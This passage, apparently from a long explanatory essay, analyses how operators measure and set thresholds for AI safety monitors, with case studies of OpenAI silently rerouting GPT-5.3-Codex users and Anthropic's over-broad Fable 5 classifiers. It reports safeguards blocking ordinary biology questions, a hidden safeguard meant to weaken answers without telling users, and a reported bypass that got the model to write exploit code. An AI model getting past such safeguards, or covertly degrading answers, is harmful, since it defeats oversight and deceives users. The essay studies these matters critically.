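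Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that with large samples, prediction-powered inference is always at least as precise as the Rogan-Gladen correction, and that PPI++ is as precise as any method can be with yes-or-no labels. They also tested the methods on three pairs of chatbots, with 414 to 494 human votes per pair, treating 10% of the votes as known. The 90% confidence intervals for a chatbot's win rate were 27 to 30 percentage points wide with PPI++ and 76 to 96 points wide with Rogan-Gladen.

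That is a big improvement on Rogan-Gladen, but it doesn't show that the judges were useful. With 41 to 49 known votes and a win rate near 50%, a standard interval from the human votes alone would be only about 24 to 26 points wide. The judges in this test were often not much better than chance, so they could add little information. Chen and colleagues also simulated only prevalences between 10% and 90%, far higher than those of the harms discussed here.

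The human-labelled sample has to come from the same traffic as the estimate. Lee and colleagues showed that prediction-powered inference becomes biased if harm is more common in the labelled sample than in the traffic, while the Rogan-Gladen correction does not. For example, suppose the judge has 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, and half of the labelled exchanges are harmful. The judge flags 4.5 percentage points fewer of these exchanges than people do, so the method adds 4.5 points to its estimate for live traffic. If the true prevalence is 0.01%, the estimate would be about 5.5%. An operator who picks more high-scoring exchanges for labelling has to weight each labelled exchange to account for its chance of selection.

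The choice of which exchanges to review also shouldn't depend on what reviewers have already found. According to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), most of this research assumes a sampling plan fixed in advance, though some recent versions allow the plan to change during sampling.

This helps little if the labelled sample contains no harm. At 10 harmful exchanges per million, a random sample of 2,000 has about a 98% chance of containing none. In that case, a judge is more useful for choosing which exchanges people review than for replacing the reviewers. If the judge marks 1% of a million unflagged exchanges, reviewers have only 10,000 to read, and every exchange they confirm as harmful is one the metric missed. Reviewers still need to check a random sample of the 990,000 exchanges the judge didn't mark, and the rule of three applies to that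 sample as before.

### Messages, sessions and users

A rate is hard to interpret without knowing what was counted. OpenAI's rate of emotional reliance was five times as high when counted by user as when counted by message. Zhang and colleagues do not combine their results into a single recall figure, because they counted recurring patterns of failure in one batch and individual defects in another.

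A small false-alarm rate per session can become a large rate per user. If a metric wrongly flags 5% of harmless sessions, and sessions are independent, about 64% of harmless users would get at least one false alarm in 20 sessions (1 − 0.95²⁰). Even at 0.05% per exchange, about 39% of users with 1,000 harmless exchanges would get one. An operator that suspends accounts after a single flag would soon suspend a large share of its most active customers.

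This accumulation can also help catch harm. A metric that flags only 5% of a harmful user's sessions would flag about 64% of such users at least once in 20 sessions. That may be good enough for an alert that opens an account review, but the metric is no use for a block that has to stop the first harmful answer.

In real traffic, a user's sessions are not independent. A malware analyst asks about malware every day, so a metric that wrongly flags one of her sessions will probably flag many others. In the extreme case, the metric flags every session from 5% of users and none from the rest. The rate per session is still 5%, but after 20 sessions each, only 5% of users have been flagged, instead of the 64% expected if sessions were independent. Those few users can hardly use the product, whereas independent errors would give most users an occasional false alarm. The two cases call for very different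 responses, and the operator can tell them apart by counting flagged users in the shadow log, as long as the log links each user's sessions.

Repeated observations of the same people also make a sample less informative than it looks. Suppose reviewers find no harm in 10,000 exchanges, 20 from each of 500 users. If each user's exchanges are either all harmful or all harmless, the reviewers have made only 500 independent observations. By the rule of three, up to 0.6% of users could have harmful exchanges, which is 20 times the 0.03% limit for 10,000 independent exchanges.

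A cluster bootstrap can account for this. The operator draws users at random from the sample, with replacement, keeps all the exchanges of each user drawn, and recalculates the rate. Repeating this thousands of times shows how much the rate would vary with a different set of users. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* redrew its 82 scientific papers 10,000 times, keeping each paper's pairs together, and also varied the judge's error rates each time. The method doesn't work if the sample contains no harm, because every redrawn sample will also contain none. In that case, the safest approach is to apply the rule of three to the number of users.

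The right unit also depends on the harm. In one of the coffee brand's test conversations, the customer mentions a dairy allergy after filling the cart, then asks to confirm the order anyway. No single message shows the problem, which is the combination of the allergy and what is already in the cart. The automatic judge tended to miss defects of this kind, although it caught some that were visible in a single reply. If people also label messages one at a time, they will miss the same cases as the metric, and measured recall will be higher than true recall.

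### Why recall tests need expert-made cases

At 10 harmful exchanges per million, an operator would have to read about 10 million random exchanges to collect 100 real examples. The practical alternative is to have specialists write harmful test cases and run them through the system. They have to know the subject well enough to judge whether an answer would really help someone do harm. Since they decide in advance which cases are harmful, the result doesn't depend on a reviewer noticing the harm.

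The cases should go through the whole system, including the part that acts on the score. Zhang and colleagues found that the ordering agent's LLM judge had noted a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations, but all 220 passed because the final check covered only crashes, missing replies and violations of a few fixed rules. Nobody had connected it to the judge's quality scores. Testing the judge alone would have given a much more favourable result.

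If a metric flags 180 of 200 cases written by experts, its recall on those cases is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 85% to 93%. The interval accounts only for random variation in which cases these experts wrote, not for how their cases differ from real misuse.

Recall on live traffic is the average recall across kinds of harm, weighted by how common each kind is. Suppose the experts' cases represent 40% of real misuse, and the metric catches 90% of that part but only 20% of the rest. Its overall recall is then 0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 20%, or 48%. The operator doesn't know the 40% or the 20%, and a larger set of similar test cases wouldn't reveal them. Wu's fixed rules showed the same gap between known and new kinds of failure.

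Constructed test cases can also make recall look lower than it is. The coffee brand's conversation generator deliberately produced many complicated orders, which the automatic check handled worst. Zhang and colleagues therefore expect the check to catch a larger share of the defects in ordinary traffic. Experts who write only difficult cases will similarly underestimate recall on everyday misuse.

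Operators should therefore report recall for each kind of test case and compare it with evidence from live traffic. Suppose the metric that caught 9 harmful exchanges in a million scored 90% on the experts' cases, and user complaints later reveal 3 harmful exchanges it missed in the same period. Its recall on that traffic was at most 9 out of 12, or 75%, which is below its score on the experts' cases. The clean sample of 10,000 unflagged exchanges puts the lower limit at roughly 3%.

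## At what score should an alert fire, and what should it do?

The right alert threshold depends on both the metric's error rates and how serious each kind of mistake is. A lower threshold catches more harmful exchanges but also flags more harmless ones. How serious those mistakes are depends on what a flag triggers, so a threshold that is fine for logging an exchange would be far too low for suspending an account.

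### The cost rule

Suppose the operator knows the probability *p* that a particular exchange is harmful. If it acts on a harmless exchange, for instance by blocking it, the mistake costs *C*_false. If it lets a harmful exchange through, the mistake costs *C*_miss. Correct decisions cost nothing. The expected cost of acting is then (1 − *p*) × *C*_false, and the expected cost of doing nothing is *p* × *C*_miss. Acting is cheaper when

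*p* × *C*_miss > (1 − *p*) × *C*_false

which rearranges to

*p* > *C*_false / (*C*_false + *C*_miss)

Only the ratio of the two costs matters, so the operator doesn't have to put a price on either.

| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Act when *p* exceeds | Wrong flags worth accepting per correct one, at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.1% | 10 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.001% | 100,000 |

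At the threshold in the last row, if one exchange in 100,000 is harmful, a random exchange already qualifies for blocking before any metric has scored it, and blocking all traffic would do no more harm than allowing all of it. An operator who really believes that missing a harmful exchange is that much worse than blocking a harmless one should ask whether to offer the service in that area at all, or look for a response that harmless users would mind less than a block.

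The threshold applies to each exchange's chance of being harmful, which is easy to confuse with the precision of all the flags together. Suppose a miss is 10 times as bad as a false alarm, which puts the threshold at 9.1%. A metric flags 100 exchanges, of which 50 have a 60% chance of being harmful and 50 have a 5% chance. The overall precision is 32.5%, but the operator should act only on the first 50, because the others are each below the threshold.

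*C*_miss must also include only the harm that acting would prevent, which may be less than the harm that occurs. If half of the people refused an answer would find it elsewhere within the hour, blocking prevents only about half of the harm.

### Turning a score into a probability

The rule requires a probability, but most metrics produce a score that looks like a probability without being calibrated. A score is calibrated if it matches how often the harm occurs, so that about 20% of exchanges scored 0.2 are harmful.

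*SIRF* (Wu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a working system whose scores overstated its accuracy. The system, also called SIRF, is a language model that the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu uses to sort accounts into risky (Black), harmless (White) and borderline (Gray). Its score is the probability that the model gives to the first token of its verdict. To check calibration, the team sorted 1,000 cases into ten bands by score and compared the average score in each band with the share of verdicts that were correct. The average gap, called the expected calibration error, was 17.6 percentage points.

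The team then tried Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve from scores to observed outcomes. When they fitted the curve on half of the cases and tested it on the other half, the gap fell to 2.9 points. The company kept using the raw score because its thresholds depend only on the order of the scores, and a curve that always rises preserves that order. Calibration and ranking are separate qualities. A version of the model without SIRF's extra training on company policy was better calibrated, with a gap of 12.8 points, but it found only 56.2% of the risky accounts at 95% precision, compared with SIRF's 71.3%.

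The cost rule does require the probability that an exchange is harmful, which a new metric rarely provides. A classifier might be perfectly calibrated on a test set in which half the exchanges are harmful, and give a live exchange a score of 0.99, or odds of 99 to 1. If only one live exchange in 100,000 is harmful, the starting odds are 1 to 99,999 instead of 1 to 1, so the odds for this exchange fall to 99 to 99,999, a probability of about 0.1%. Blocking it would be a clear mistake if a miss were 10 times as bad as a false alarm, and roughly break-even at 1,000 times. This correction assumes that live harmful and harmless exchanges are of the same kinds as those in the test set, which is often untrue.

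Calibrating on labelled live traffic is safer, but checking a low threshold takes many labels. To check a threshold of 0.1%, reviewers would need to label about 10,000 exchanges with scores near it to find about 10 harmful ones, and the 95% confidence interval would still run from 0.05% to 0.18%. For a threshold of 0.001%, they would need to label about a million. The rule is therefore hardest to apply to the harms that would be worst to miss, because those have the lowest thresholds.

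The calibration gap also has to be small near the alert threshold, not just on average. When harm is very rare, a metric that gave every exchange the same tiny probability would be almost perfectly calibrated but would detect nothing.

### Setting a threshold without probabilities

An operator without calibrated probabilities can start from the number of false alarms it will tolerate. Suppose it allows a false-positive rate of 0.05%. It collects the scores of 100,000 harmless exchanges and puts the threshold just below the 50th highest. Because nearly all live traffic is harmless, a shadow log can stand in for the harmless sample. The method needs no harmful examples, which makes it attractive for a new metric. (With only 50 exchanges above the line, the true rate could still be anywhere from about 0.037% to 0.066%.)

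An operator who sets the threshold by a false-positive budget ignores how much harm the metric catches. They would choose the same threshold whether the metric caught 90% of the harm or none of it, and would keep that threshold if harm became ten times as common.

If people review the flags, the number of cases they can read also limits the flag rate. Suppose four reviewers each read for six hours a day at five minutes per case, for a total of 288 cases. The operator reserves 38 of these for a random sample of unflagged exchanges, which leaves 250 alerts. On a service with 10 million exchanges a day, the threshold should be near the 250th-highest score of a typical day, which gives a flag rate of 0.0025%. At the 0.05% flag rate of Anthropic's shadow trial, the same service would need about 70 reviewers to read every flag.

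Setting the threshold by how many alerts reviewers can read lets them read every alert on an ordinary day, but it makes safety depend on staffing. If traffic doubles and the team doesn't grow, the threshold has to rise and recall will fall, even though the metric hasn't changed. The team also has no spare time to recover from a busy day. If reviewers can read 250 alerts a day and an ordinary day produces 250, a day with 400 leaves a backlog of 150 that they will never clear.

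The third method minimises a weighted sum of both error rates, as Kramár and colleagues did for their Gemini probes. Their validation data contained only ordinary prompts and short attacks, so the quantity they minimised was in effect

(50 × *false-positive rate* + 5 × *miss rate*) / 55

At first sight they seem to consider a false alarm ten times as bad as a missed attack. But these are weights on rates, and there are vastly more harmless exchanges than attacks. With prevalence *p*, the expected cost per exchange is

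(1 − *p*) × *C*_false × *false-positive rate* + *p* × *C*_miss × *miss rate*

When *p* is small, the two expressions agree only if *C*_miss / *C*_false is about 0.1 / *p*. Using the weights therefore means treating a missed attack as about 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm if one prompt in 100,000 is an attack, and about 100 times as bad if one in 1,000 is. An operator that copies the weights without knowing its own prevalence doesn't know which ratio it has adopted.

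One way to choose a threshold is to set a target for a single rate. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes a classifier that flags conversations about cybersecurity, with its threshold set to catch at least 90% of them. A recall target suits this first stage because a second model checks the conversations it flags. Wu and colleagues instead chose the lowest threshold that achieved 95% precision.

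A precision target holds only for the mix of cases used to set it. In SIRF's main test set, 596 of the 1,000 accounts were risky. At the threshold for 95% precision, the model correctly flagged about 425 of them and wrongly flagged about 22 of the other 404, a false-positive rate of roughly 5.5%. If only 1% of accounts were risky and the error rates stayed the same, precision at that threshold would fall to about 12%.

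### Two thresholds and a middle band

Many exchanges are neither clearly harmless nor clearly harmful, so an operator can set two thresholds. The operator lets through everything that scores below the lower one, acts on everything above the upper one, and sends the rest to a stronger classifier or a person. Wu and colleagues trace the idea of declining to decide uncertain cases to a 1970 article by Chow on the trade-off between errors and rejections.

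The cost rule extends to this design. Suppose a review costs *R* and always gives the right answer. Letting an exchange through has a lower expected cost than reviewing it when *p* × *C*_miss < *R*, so the lower threshold is *R* / *C*_miss. Acting at once has a lower expected cost than reviewing when (1 − *p*) × *C*_false < *R*, so the upper threshold is 1 − *R* / *C*_false. If a miss costs 10 times as much as a false alarm and a review costs a fifth as much, the operator should let through anything below 2%, block anything above 80% and review the rest. A single threshold would have blocked everything above 9.1%. Most of the benefit goes to harmless users with scores between 9.1% and 80%, who now get a review before anyone refuses them.

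The larger model that takes the second look also makes mistakes, which limits how wide the band should be. Kramár and colleagues tested a simple version, with a band extending equally far on both sides of the probe's threshold, and a better one in which the band's two thresholds could move independently. Widening the band helped only up to a point. After that, sending more cases to the larger model increased the error, because it got some cases wrong that the probe had gotten right.

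A chatbot user won't wait twenty minutes for a person to review an answer, so another model usually has to review outputs that score in the middle band during a live conversation. People are better suited to decisions about accounts and to reviewing agent actions that can wait.

The default action for the middle band can matter as much as the thresholds. At Xiaohongshu, an older model first flags accounts and places them under restrictions that the company calls flow control. SIRF then examines them. The company automatically escalates the accounts that SIRF most confidently labels Black, releases those it confidently labels White, and never resolves Gray cases automatically. Of the models that Wu and colleagues tested, the best found only 48 of 250 Gray accounts (19.2%) at 95% precision. The team advises routing such a class elsewhere instead of looking for a threshold.

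Gray accounts stay under the restrictions that the older model imposed rather than going to a human reviewer. This spares them a harsher penalty, but a harmless account that the older model flagged by mistake remains restricted. An operator copying the design should decide whether to restrict its own undecided cases while they wait.

The production results are encouraging but incomplete. After a version of SIRF took over decisions about frozen accounts, wrongful penalties fell by about 70%. In a randomised comparison, more users were active each week when SIRF made the releases. Wu and colleagues infer from this that the released users were genuine, but they report no figure for harm done by released accounts, and fraudsters are active too. They also set the cut-off for automatic escalation at the 99th percentile of Black scores, yet report that about 10% of all flagged accounts are escalated.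 These figures are hard to reconcile unless the percentile was taken over a different group of accounts or many accounts had the same score.

### From a log entry to a suspended account

The table lists how an operator can respond to a flag, from mildest to harshest. Each response does different harm when it is wrong, so each needs its own threshold, even if all use the same score.

| Response | Can the operator undo it? | Who notices a mistake? | Precision it needs |
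|---|---|---|---|
| Log the flag | Yes, by deleting the record | Nobody, until someone samples the log | Almost none |
| Sample for review | Mostly, though a stranger has read a private exchange | The reviewer | Low, if reviewers find enough harm to learn from |
| Alert a person | Yes, apart from the staff time | The person who gets the alert | High enough that staff keep reading |
| Warn the user | Only with an apology | The user, at once | Moderate, since a wrong warning is an accusation |
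| Slow or restrict | Yes, but not the delay | The user, if the operator gives the reason | Moderate, and higher the longer it lasts |
| Fall back to a weaker model | For later requests; the user may have to redo earlier work | The user, but only with a notice | Moderate, if the weaker model can do most of the work |
| Block the output | The user can ask again, unless the need was urgent | The user, at once; the operator only through complaints | Set by the cost of the harm, and sometimes very low |
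| Suspend the account | Access can return, but lost time and customers may not | The user, at once, through an appeal | Very high, normally with a person confirming it |

The required precision doesn't rise steadily down the table, because a harsher response may also prevent more harm. Suppose wrongly blocking one answer does 1 unit of harm, while a correct block prevents 800. Blocking is then better than doing nothing when *p* exceeds 1/801, or about 0.12%. Suspending the account prevents slightly more harm, 900 units, but does 500 units of harm if the user is innocent. Suspension is better than doing nothing above 36%. But the operator could also just block. Compared with blocking, suspension prevents 100 more units of harm but does 499 more to an innocent user, so it is the better choice only above 83%. A team that compares suspension only with doing nothing will suspend far too many people.

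The third column deserves more attention than it gets. A user who is wrongly blocked notices immediately and can respond. When GPT-5.5 blocks a request, OpenAI's notice mentions a possible cybersecurity risk, suggests rephrasing if the flag seems wrong, and points security professionals to a programme for authorised access. With a silent fallback, the user still gets an answer, which only seems a bit worse. Users who don't know that the operator has acted won't complain, and the operator may conclude from the lack of complaints that its metric rarely makes mistakes.

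When an alert only logs an output or sends it for review, user complaints will reveal few of its errors. But these errors do much less damage than wrongly blocking an output, and reviewers can find them by sampling. Logging and review therefore suit a metric whose precision nobody has measured yet.

### When nobody reads the alerts

Alerting a person seems safer than blocking because someone considers the case before anything happens to the user. This works only if that person reads the alert in time and with some care. People who receive mostly false alarms tend to stop reading them that way (alert fatigue).

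Suppose 100 of a service's exchanges are harmful on a given day. The review team described above can read 250 alerts, and at the threshold that produces 250 alerts, 50 are correct, so the team finds 50 harmful exchanges. A manager then lowers the threshold, and the metric flags 80 of the 100 harmful exchanges but sends 2,500 alerts. Recall has risen from 50% to 80%, but the team can still read only 250 alerts. If it picks them at random, it will find about 8 harmful exchanges instead of 50. Reading the highest-scoring alerts first would bring the number back to 50, as long as the longer queue didn't make the reviewers careless.

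Reviewers may well become careless, since Axelsson expected most people to stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings were false. If that's right, people reading the flags from the second stage of OpenAI's cybersecurity monitor would soon stop trusting them. In a test on deliberately difficult material, OpenAI found that 37.1% of the flagged prompts and 24.1% of the flagged responses were truly high-risk or harmful. That is roughly two false alarms per correct flag for prompts and three for responses, though the rates on ordinary traffic could be quite different. OpenAI accepted these false alarms in return for higher recall, which was 77.8% for prompts and 88.8% for responses. Automated analysis checks the flags first, and people review only certain high-risk cases.

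People can be too inattentive to catch obvious harm, as when Anthropic's paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands in Claude Code. The testers weren't trained reviewers, and the experiment didn't compare people who saw many prompts with people who saw few, so we can't tell whether the number of prompts caused the inattention. Still, an operator who assumes that its staff will catch nearly everything they review should test this, for example by adding known harmful cases to the queue and counting how many the staff report.

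There is a strong case for blocking outputs instead of sending alerts when harm happens within seconds, because even an attentive reviewer would arrive too late. But if reviewers ignore a metric's alerts because 98% of them are false, then 98% of its blocks at the same threshold would also be false. It may be better to raise the threshold or add a second classifier.

Another option is to decide in advance what happens if nobody responds, as OpenAI does with the 30-minute limit in its own training runs. For example, if an agent is about to delete a customer's database, the system could pause it, alert a person, and block the deletion if no one answers by the deadline. This causes little disruption when the action can wait and alerts are few, but it would be a poor way to handle a chat message.

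### Single events and patterns

An operator can also set alerts on the total number of flags, which may be useful even when the metric is far too imprecise to justify action on any one exchange.

One kind of total is the flag rate of the whole service. If a metric produces about 500 flags a day, nearly all of them false, and the flags are independent, the daily count will usually stay between about 456 and 544. A day with 650 flags is then strong evidence that something has changed, though no one can tell from the count which flags are the extra ones. In practice, flags come in clusters because one user can cause many of them, so the operator should take the normal range from previous weeks instead. The cause of an increase may also be innocent, such as a new customer that sells security software, so a rising rate should lead to an investigation rather than to blocking users.

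The other total is the number of flags on one account. Suppose a metric wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless exchanges and a typical user has 200 exchanges a week. If errors are independent, the chance that a harmless user gets three or more flags in a week is about 1 in 6,500. With a million such users, alerting at three flags would produce around 155 false alerts a week, compared with about 100,000 if every flag triggered an alert. A user who makes 20 harmful requests in the same week will get about 10 flags even if the metric catches only half of them.

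The same count is unfair to heavy users, because with 2,000 exchanges a week the chance of three or more false flags rises to about 8%. The operator therefore has to take usage into account. The count also doesn't distinguish the misuser from a malware analyst, who will get the same 10 flags in 200 exchanges if the metric flags 5% of her questions.

Patterns do matter for some harms. OpenAI concluded from its study of past threats that serious cyber operations are best assessed as whole campaigns rather than separate actions. A request to look for weaknesses in code might come from the code's owner or from an intruder, and the requests before and after it may show which. OpenAI therefore keeps a running total of risk for each account, with strikes and expert reviews. Depending on the case, it may warn the user, restrict access to the model's advanced cyber abilities, or suspend or ban the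 account.

It also calls enforcement against whole accounts "a relatively coarse-grained tool", and expected the monitor to flag some important and valuable uses of GPT-5.3-Codex.

### The rerouting of GPT-5.3-Codex users

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for programming, on 5 February 2026. It was the first model the company treated as highly capable in cybersecurity. OpenAI had no definite proof that it had reached that level, but couldn't rule it out. As one precaution, OpenAI sent traffic to GPT-5.2, an older and less capable model, when automated monitors detected suspicious cyber activity.

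OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), published on the day of the release, warned developers and security professionals that the safeguards might affect their work "while we calibrate our policies and classifiers". It also announced a programme that let people keep their access by verifying their identity. The fallback was therefore active before its calibration was complete, and its errors were most likely to harm defenders, whom OpenAI particularly wanted to help.

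The errors also affected work unrelated to security. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, the documentation for these safeguards, says they may occasionally flag "legitimate or non-cybersecurity activity" and asks users to report mistakes through a feedback command. It predicts that the safeguards will affect a very small portion of traffic but doesn't say how many users were wrongly flagged. Some people discussing the case online blamed a bug that OpenAI had since fixed. The documentation doesn't mention a bug and attributes the problem to policies and classifiers that still needed calibrating.

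When OpenAI wrote that page, it was already rerouting requests, but only the latest test version of its command-line program told users. The company expected to add the message to its other products within days. In a post from 12 February, *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026), a paying user reported that the model suddenly became much slower and "got very different feeling". The user turned on detailed logging and found GPT-5.2 named as the model that had answered. According to a later comment in the thread, the rerouting came back even after identity verification. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, another user complained of "false triggers about cybersecurity" that locked people out until they verified their identity.

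These individual complaints can't show how common the problem was. The log shows which model answered but not why, so it doesn't prove that the metric had wrongly flagged this user. The post is better evidence about the missing notice. Someone who pays for one model and gets another has to suspect the switch, find the logs and understand them before reporting a mistake. Most users would probably have thought that the new model was performing badly that day. While the notices were missing, any count of false positives based on the feedback command would have been too low.

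OpenAI also applied the response to whole accounts, so a false alarm could affect all of a user's work until they regained GPT-5.3-Codex by joining the access programme. If a programmer sends 500 requests a week and the metric wrongly flags one, a request-level check sends only that one to the weaker model, while an account-level check may send hundreds. OpenAI recognised that the programme wouldn't suit everyone and planned to move to request-level checks in most cases.

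Checking single requests limits the effect of each error, but it is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's view that serious attacks show up over whole campaigns. The operator can address both concerns by using the account's history as evidence and limiting its response to the current request. A request for help with malware from an account with ten recent flags would then go to the weaker model, but the same person's question about a spreadsheet would not.

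OpenAI's later rules for developers using its cyber models through the API still include account-level penalties. If suspicious activity passes certain thresholds, OpenAI may temporarily revoke access, and customers must contact support to regain it before a seven-day period ends. If a company sends a separate identifier for each of its users, OpenAI may cut off only the user concerned, after warnings and a human review. It may cut off the whole company if the company sends no identifiers. Customers whose data OpenAI does not retain also face checks on each request, which can stop an answer partway through.

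## When is it right to block before the error rates are known?

OpenAI began rerouting GPT-5.3-Codex users before it had finished calibrating its classifiers. Four months later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with classifiers it knew were too broad. The reasons it has since given amount to a general argument for blocking first and measuring afterwards.

### The argument for blocking first

The argument has four premises:

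1. The worst harm that the metric could miss is catastrophic and can't be undone.
2. A false block does little harm, and the operator can undo it.
3. The operator can narrow a broad block later.
4. The alternative is to withhold the whole model from everyone.

If all four are true, the operator should block broadly at launch and reduce false alarms afterwards. When a missed harmful output would do very severe damage, blocking is justified even if harm is very unlikely, so the operator doesn't need precise error rates to start. If refusing every biology question would do less harm than answering the few dangerous ones, the operator can block the whole subject.

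Fable 5's biology safeguard came close to being a case of blocking before the error rates were known. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) says the company intentionally launched the model with "almost all biology queries blocked". The false-positive rate on harmless biology questions must therefore have been close to 100%, so it was not really unknown. Anthropic didn't yet have a metric that could block fewer harmless questions without letting dangerous requests through.

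### Launch week

Fable 5 came out on 9 June 2026. It shares an underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of Anthropic's partners. Fable 5's classifiers screened for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for distillation, which means using a model's answers to train a competing model. In Anthropic's own apps, a flagged request went to the older Claude Opus 4.8, and the user was supposed to see a notice. Anthropic said at launch that the safeguards fired in less than 5% of sessions on average.

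Judging by what it published, Anthropic had tested the safeguards' resistance to attack much more thoroughly than it had measured false alarms. Outside testers spent over 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a single method that unlocks a whole class of harmful answers. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short initial test. On harmless requests, the launch announcement gave only the session figure and a warning that some would trigger the classifiers.

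Complaints began at once. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, the question "What is protein?" triggered a switch to Opus 4.8 the day after launch, though the same question soon got a normal answer.

A pseudonymous tester, seconds0, asked Fable 5 to answer 120 harmless exam questions, 15 from each of eight subjects. The system blocked all 15 questions on school biology, 11 on virology, 9 on chemistry and 8 on medicine, but none on computer security, mathematics, philosophy or econometrics. Opus 4.8 answered all 120, so Fable 5's classifiers probably caused the blocks, rather than the questions themselves.

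Nobody has reviewed this test, and its overall block rate of 36% reflects the tester's choice of subjects. The tester also overstated the importance of the gap between school biology and virology, which is a difference of only four questions and could easily be due to chance. But the high rates in biology are consistent with what Anthropic later said about its own launch settings.

### The safeguard that users could not see

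The system card, a technical document published with the model, described another safeguard that would make Fable 5's answers less effective without telling the user. It would apply when a request appeared to target "frontier LLM development", such as building the infrastructure to train a large language model. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations (quoted in Willison, 2026).

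The safeguard would have weakened 30% of the answers those organisations received if they sent 0.1% of all traffic, or 3% if they sent 1%.

*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* argued that the line between frontier development and other AI research, including much safety research, is extremely blurry, and that Anthropic's classifiers had a history of firing too often. Late on 10 June, after a day of angry reactions, Anthropic said it would replace the hidden safeguard with the visible fallback it used for cybersecurity and biology.

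In a statement reproduced by Willison, Anthropic explained why it first chose a hidden safeguard. It said users can probe a visible safeguard, so a visible one has to be robust, which takes time. Anthropic could target a hidden one more narrowly, release it quickly and expect very few false positives. The company now calls that choice "the wrong tradeoff" and has apologised.

Narrower targeting reduces false alarms, but users can't report the remaining ones if they don't know the safeguard exists, as with OpenAI's silent rerouting. Someone who gets a deliberately weakened answer may also build on it for weeks, so the harm is neither mild nor easy to undo.

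### The safety margin

On 12 June, the US government placed export controls on both models after Amazon researchers reported a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with the new cybersecurity classifier, which blocked the reported technique almost every time but flagged harmless coding more often.

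In its account of these events, Anthropic explained the reasoning behind its safety margin. If all requests were lined up from clearly harmless to clearly harmful, the margin would be the probably harmless requests just before the point where requests become harmful, which Anthropic also blocks. Anthropic can make the margin larger or smaller.

The margin allows for classifier mistakes, since a harmful request that looks a little safer than it is will still fall inside it. It also limits the damage from a partial bypass, because someone who gets slightly past the boundary reaches only requests that Anthropic would have preferred to allow anyway.

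Anthropic says this is what happened with the Amazon report. The technique led Fable 5 to find some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. All eight older or rival models that Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration. By this account the margin worked as intended, although the model was off the market for 19 days.

Suppose harmful requests score 0.8 on average and harmless biology questions score 0.4, and both sets of scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1. A threshold of 0.7 would miss 16% of the harmful requests and flag 0.1% of the harmless questions. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 to add a safety margin would reduce the share of harmful requests missed to 0.1%, but raise the share of harmless questions flagged to 16%.

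The operator could then remove about 86% of the false alarms in two ways. Raising the threshold to 0.6 would reduce the false-positive rate to 2.3% but increase the miss rate to 2.3%, about 17 times what it was. Retraining the classifier until harmless questions scored only 0.3 on average would reduce false alarms by the same amount, so users would notice the same improvement, but the miss rate would stay at 0.1%.

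### What Anthropic's figures measure

The table shows how the safeguards changed after launch.

| Date in 2026 | Change | Figure from Anthropic | What the figure leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Launch | Safeguards fire in less than 5% of sessions | How many of those sessions were harmless |
| 1 July | New cybersecurity classifier | Over 99% of attempts with the reported technique blocked | Recall on other harmful requests, and how many more false alarms there were |
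| 7 August | Retrained biology classifier | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks | Whether the classifier misses more harm |
| 1 September | Fable 5.1 | About 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session in Claude Code | How much of the fall came from a change in the rules |
| 9 November | Fable 5.2 | About 55% fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1 | Whether the classifiers miss more harm |

The launch figure is a fallback rate, so it includes correct flags as well as false positives. It is also a share of all sessions, most of which had nothing to do with the blocked subjects. If 4% of sessions involved biology and the classifiers flagged every one, the overall rate could still be under 5%, even though no biologist could use the model for work.

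For the August update, Anthropic rewrote the rules for what the classifier should flag, describing harmless uses in more detail. It asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, then retrained the classifier on new data. This resembles the retraining in the example, which reduces false alarms without adding misses. But Anthropic's illustration also shows the boundary moving towards the harmful end, as it does when an operator raises the threshold.

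The announcement doesn't give miss rates from before and after the update, which would show whether the classifier had become less strict. Anthropic says only that it had verified that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research. The 85% fall in fallbacks is good evidence that ordinary users had fewer interruptions, but it doesn't measure how much harm got through.

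Anthropic also described the same 85% in two ways. In August, it said that biology-related fallbacks had fallen by 85% across its products. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says that the safeguards fire 85% less often on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. The two descriptions would be equivalent only if such requests accounted for nearly all the fallbacks.

The cybersecurity figure for September has a similar problem. Anthropic first says that its newest safeguards "block 60% fewer false positives", then that Claude Code users can expect about 60% fewer interventions. Part of the drop in interventions came from allowing Fable 5.1 to look for software vulnerabilities, which Fable 5's classifiers had partly blocked on purpose, so some of the interventions that disappeared were correct under the old rules. If Anthropic used the stricter July classifier as its baseline,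 the September update may also have partly reversed July's increase in false alarms.

The latest change came with Fable 5.2. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that in early testing, cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%, and that Anthropic considers the safeguards as robust as before. Combining the two biology reductions would give a total fall of about 91% since launch, but this is a rough estimate because the measurements come from different models and periods.

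### How the blocks affected outside tests

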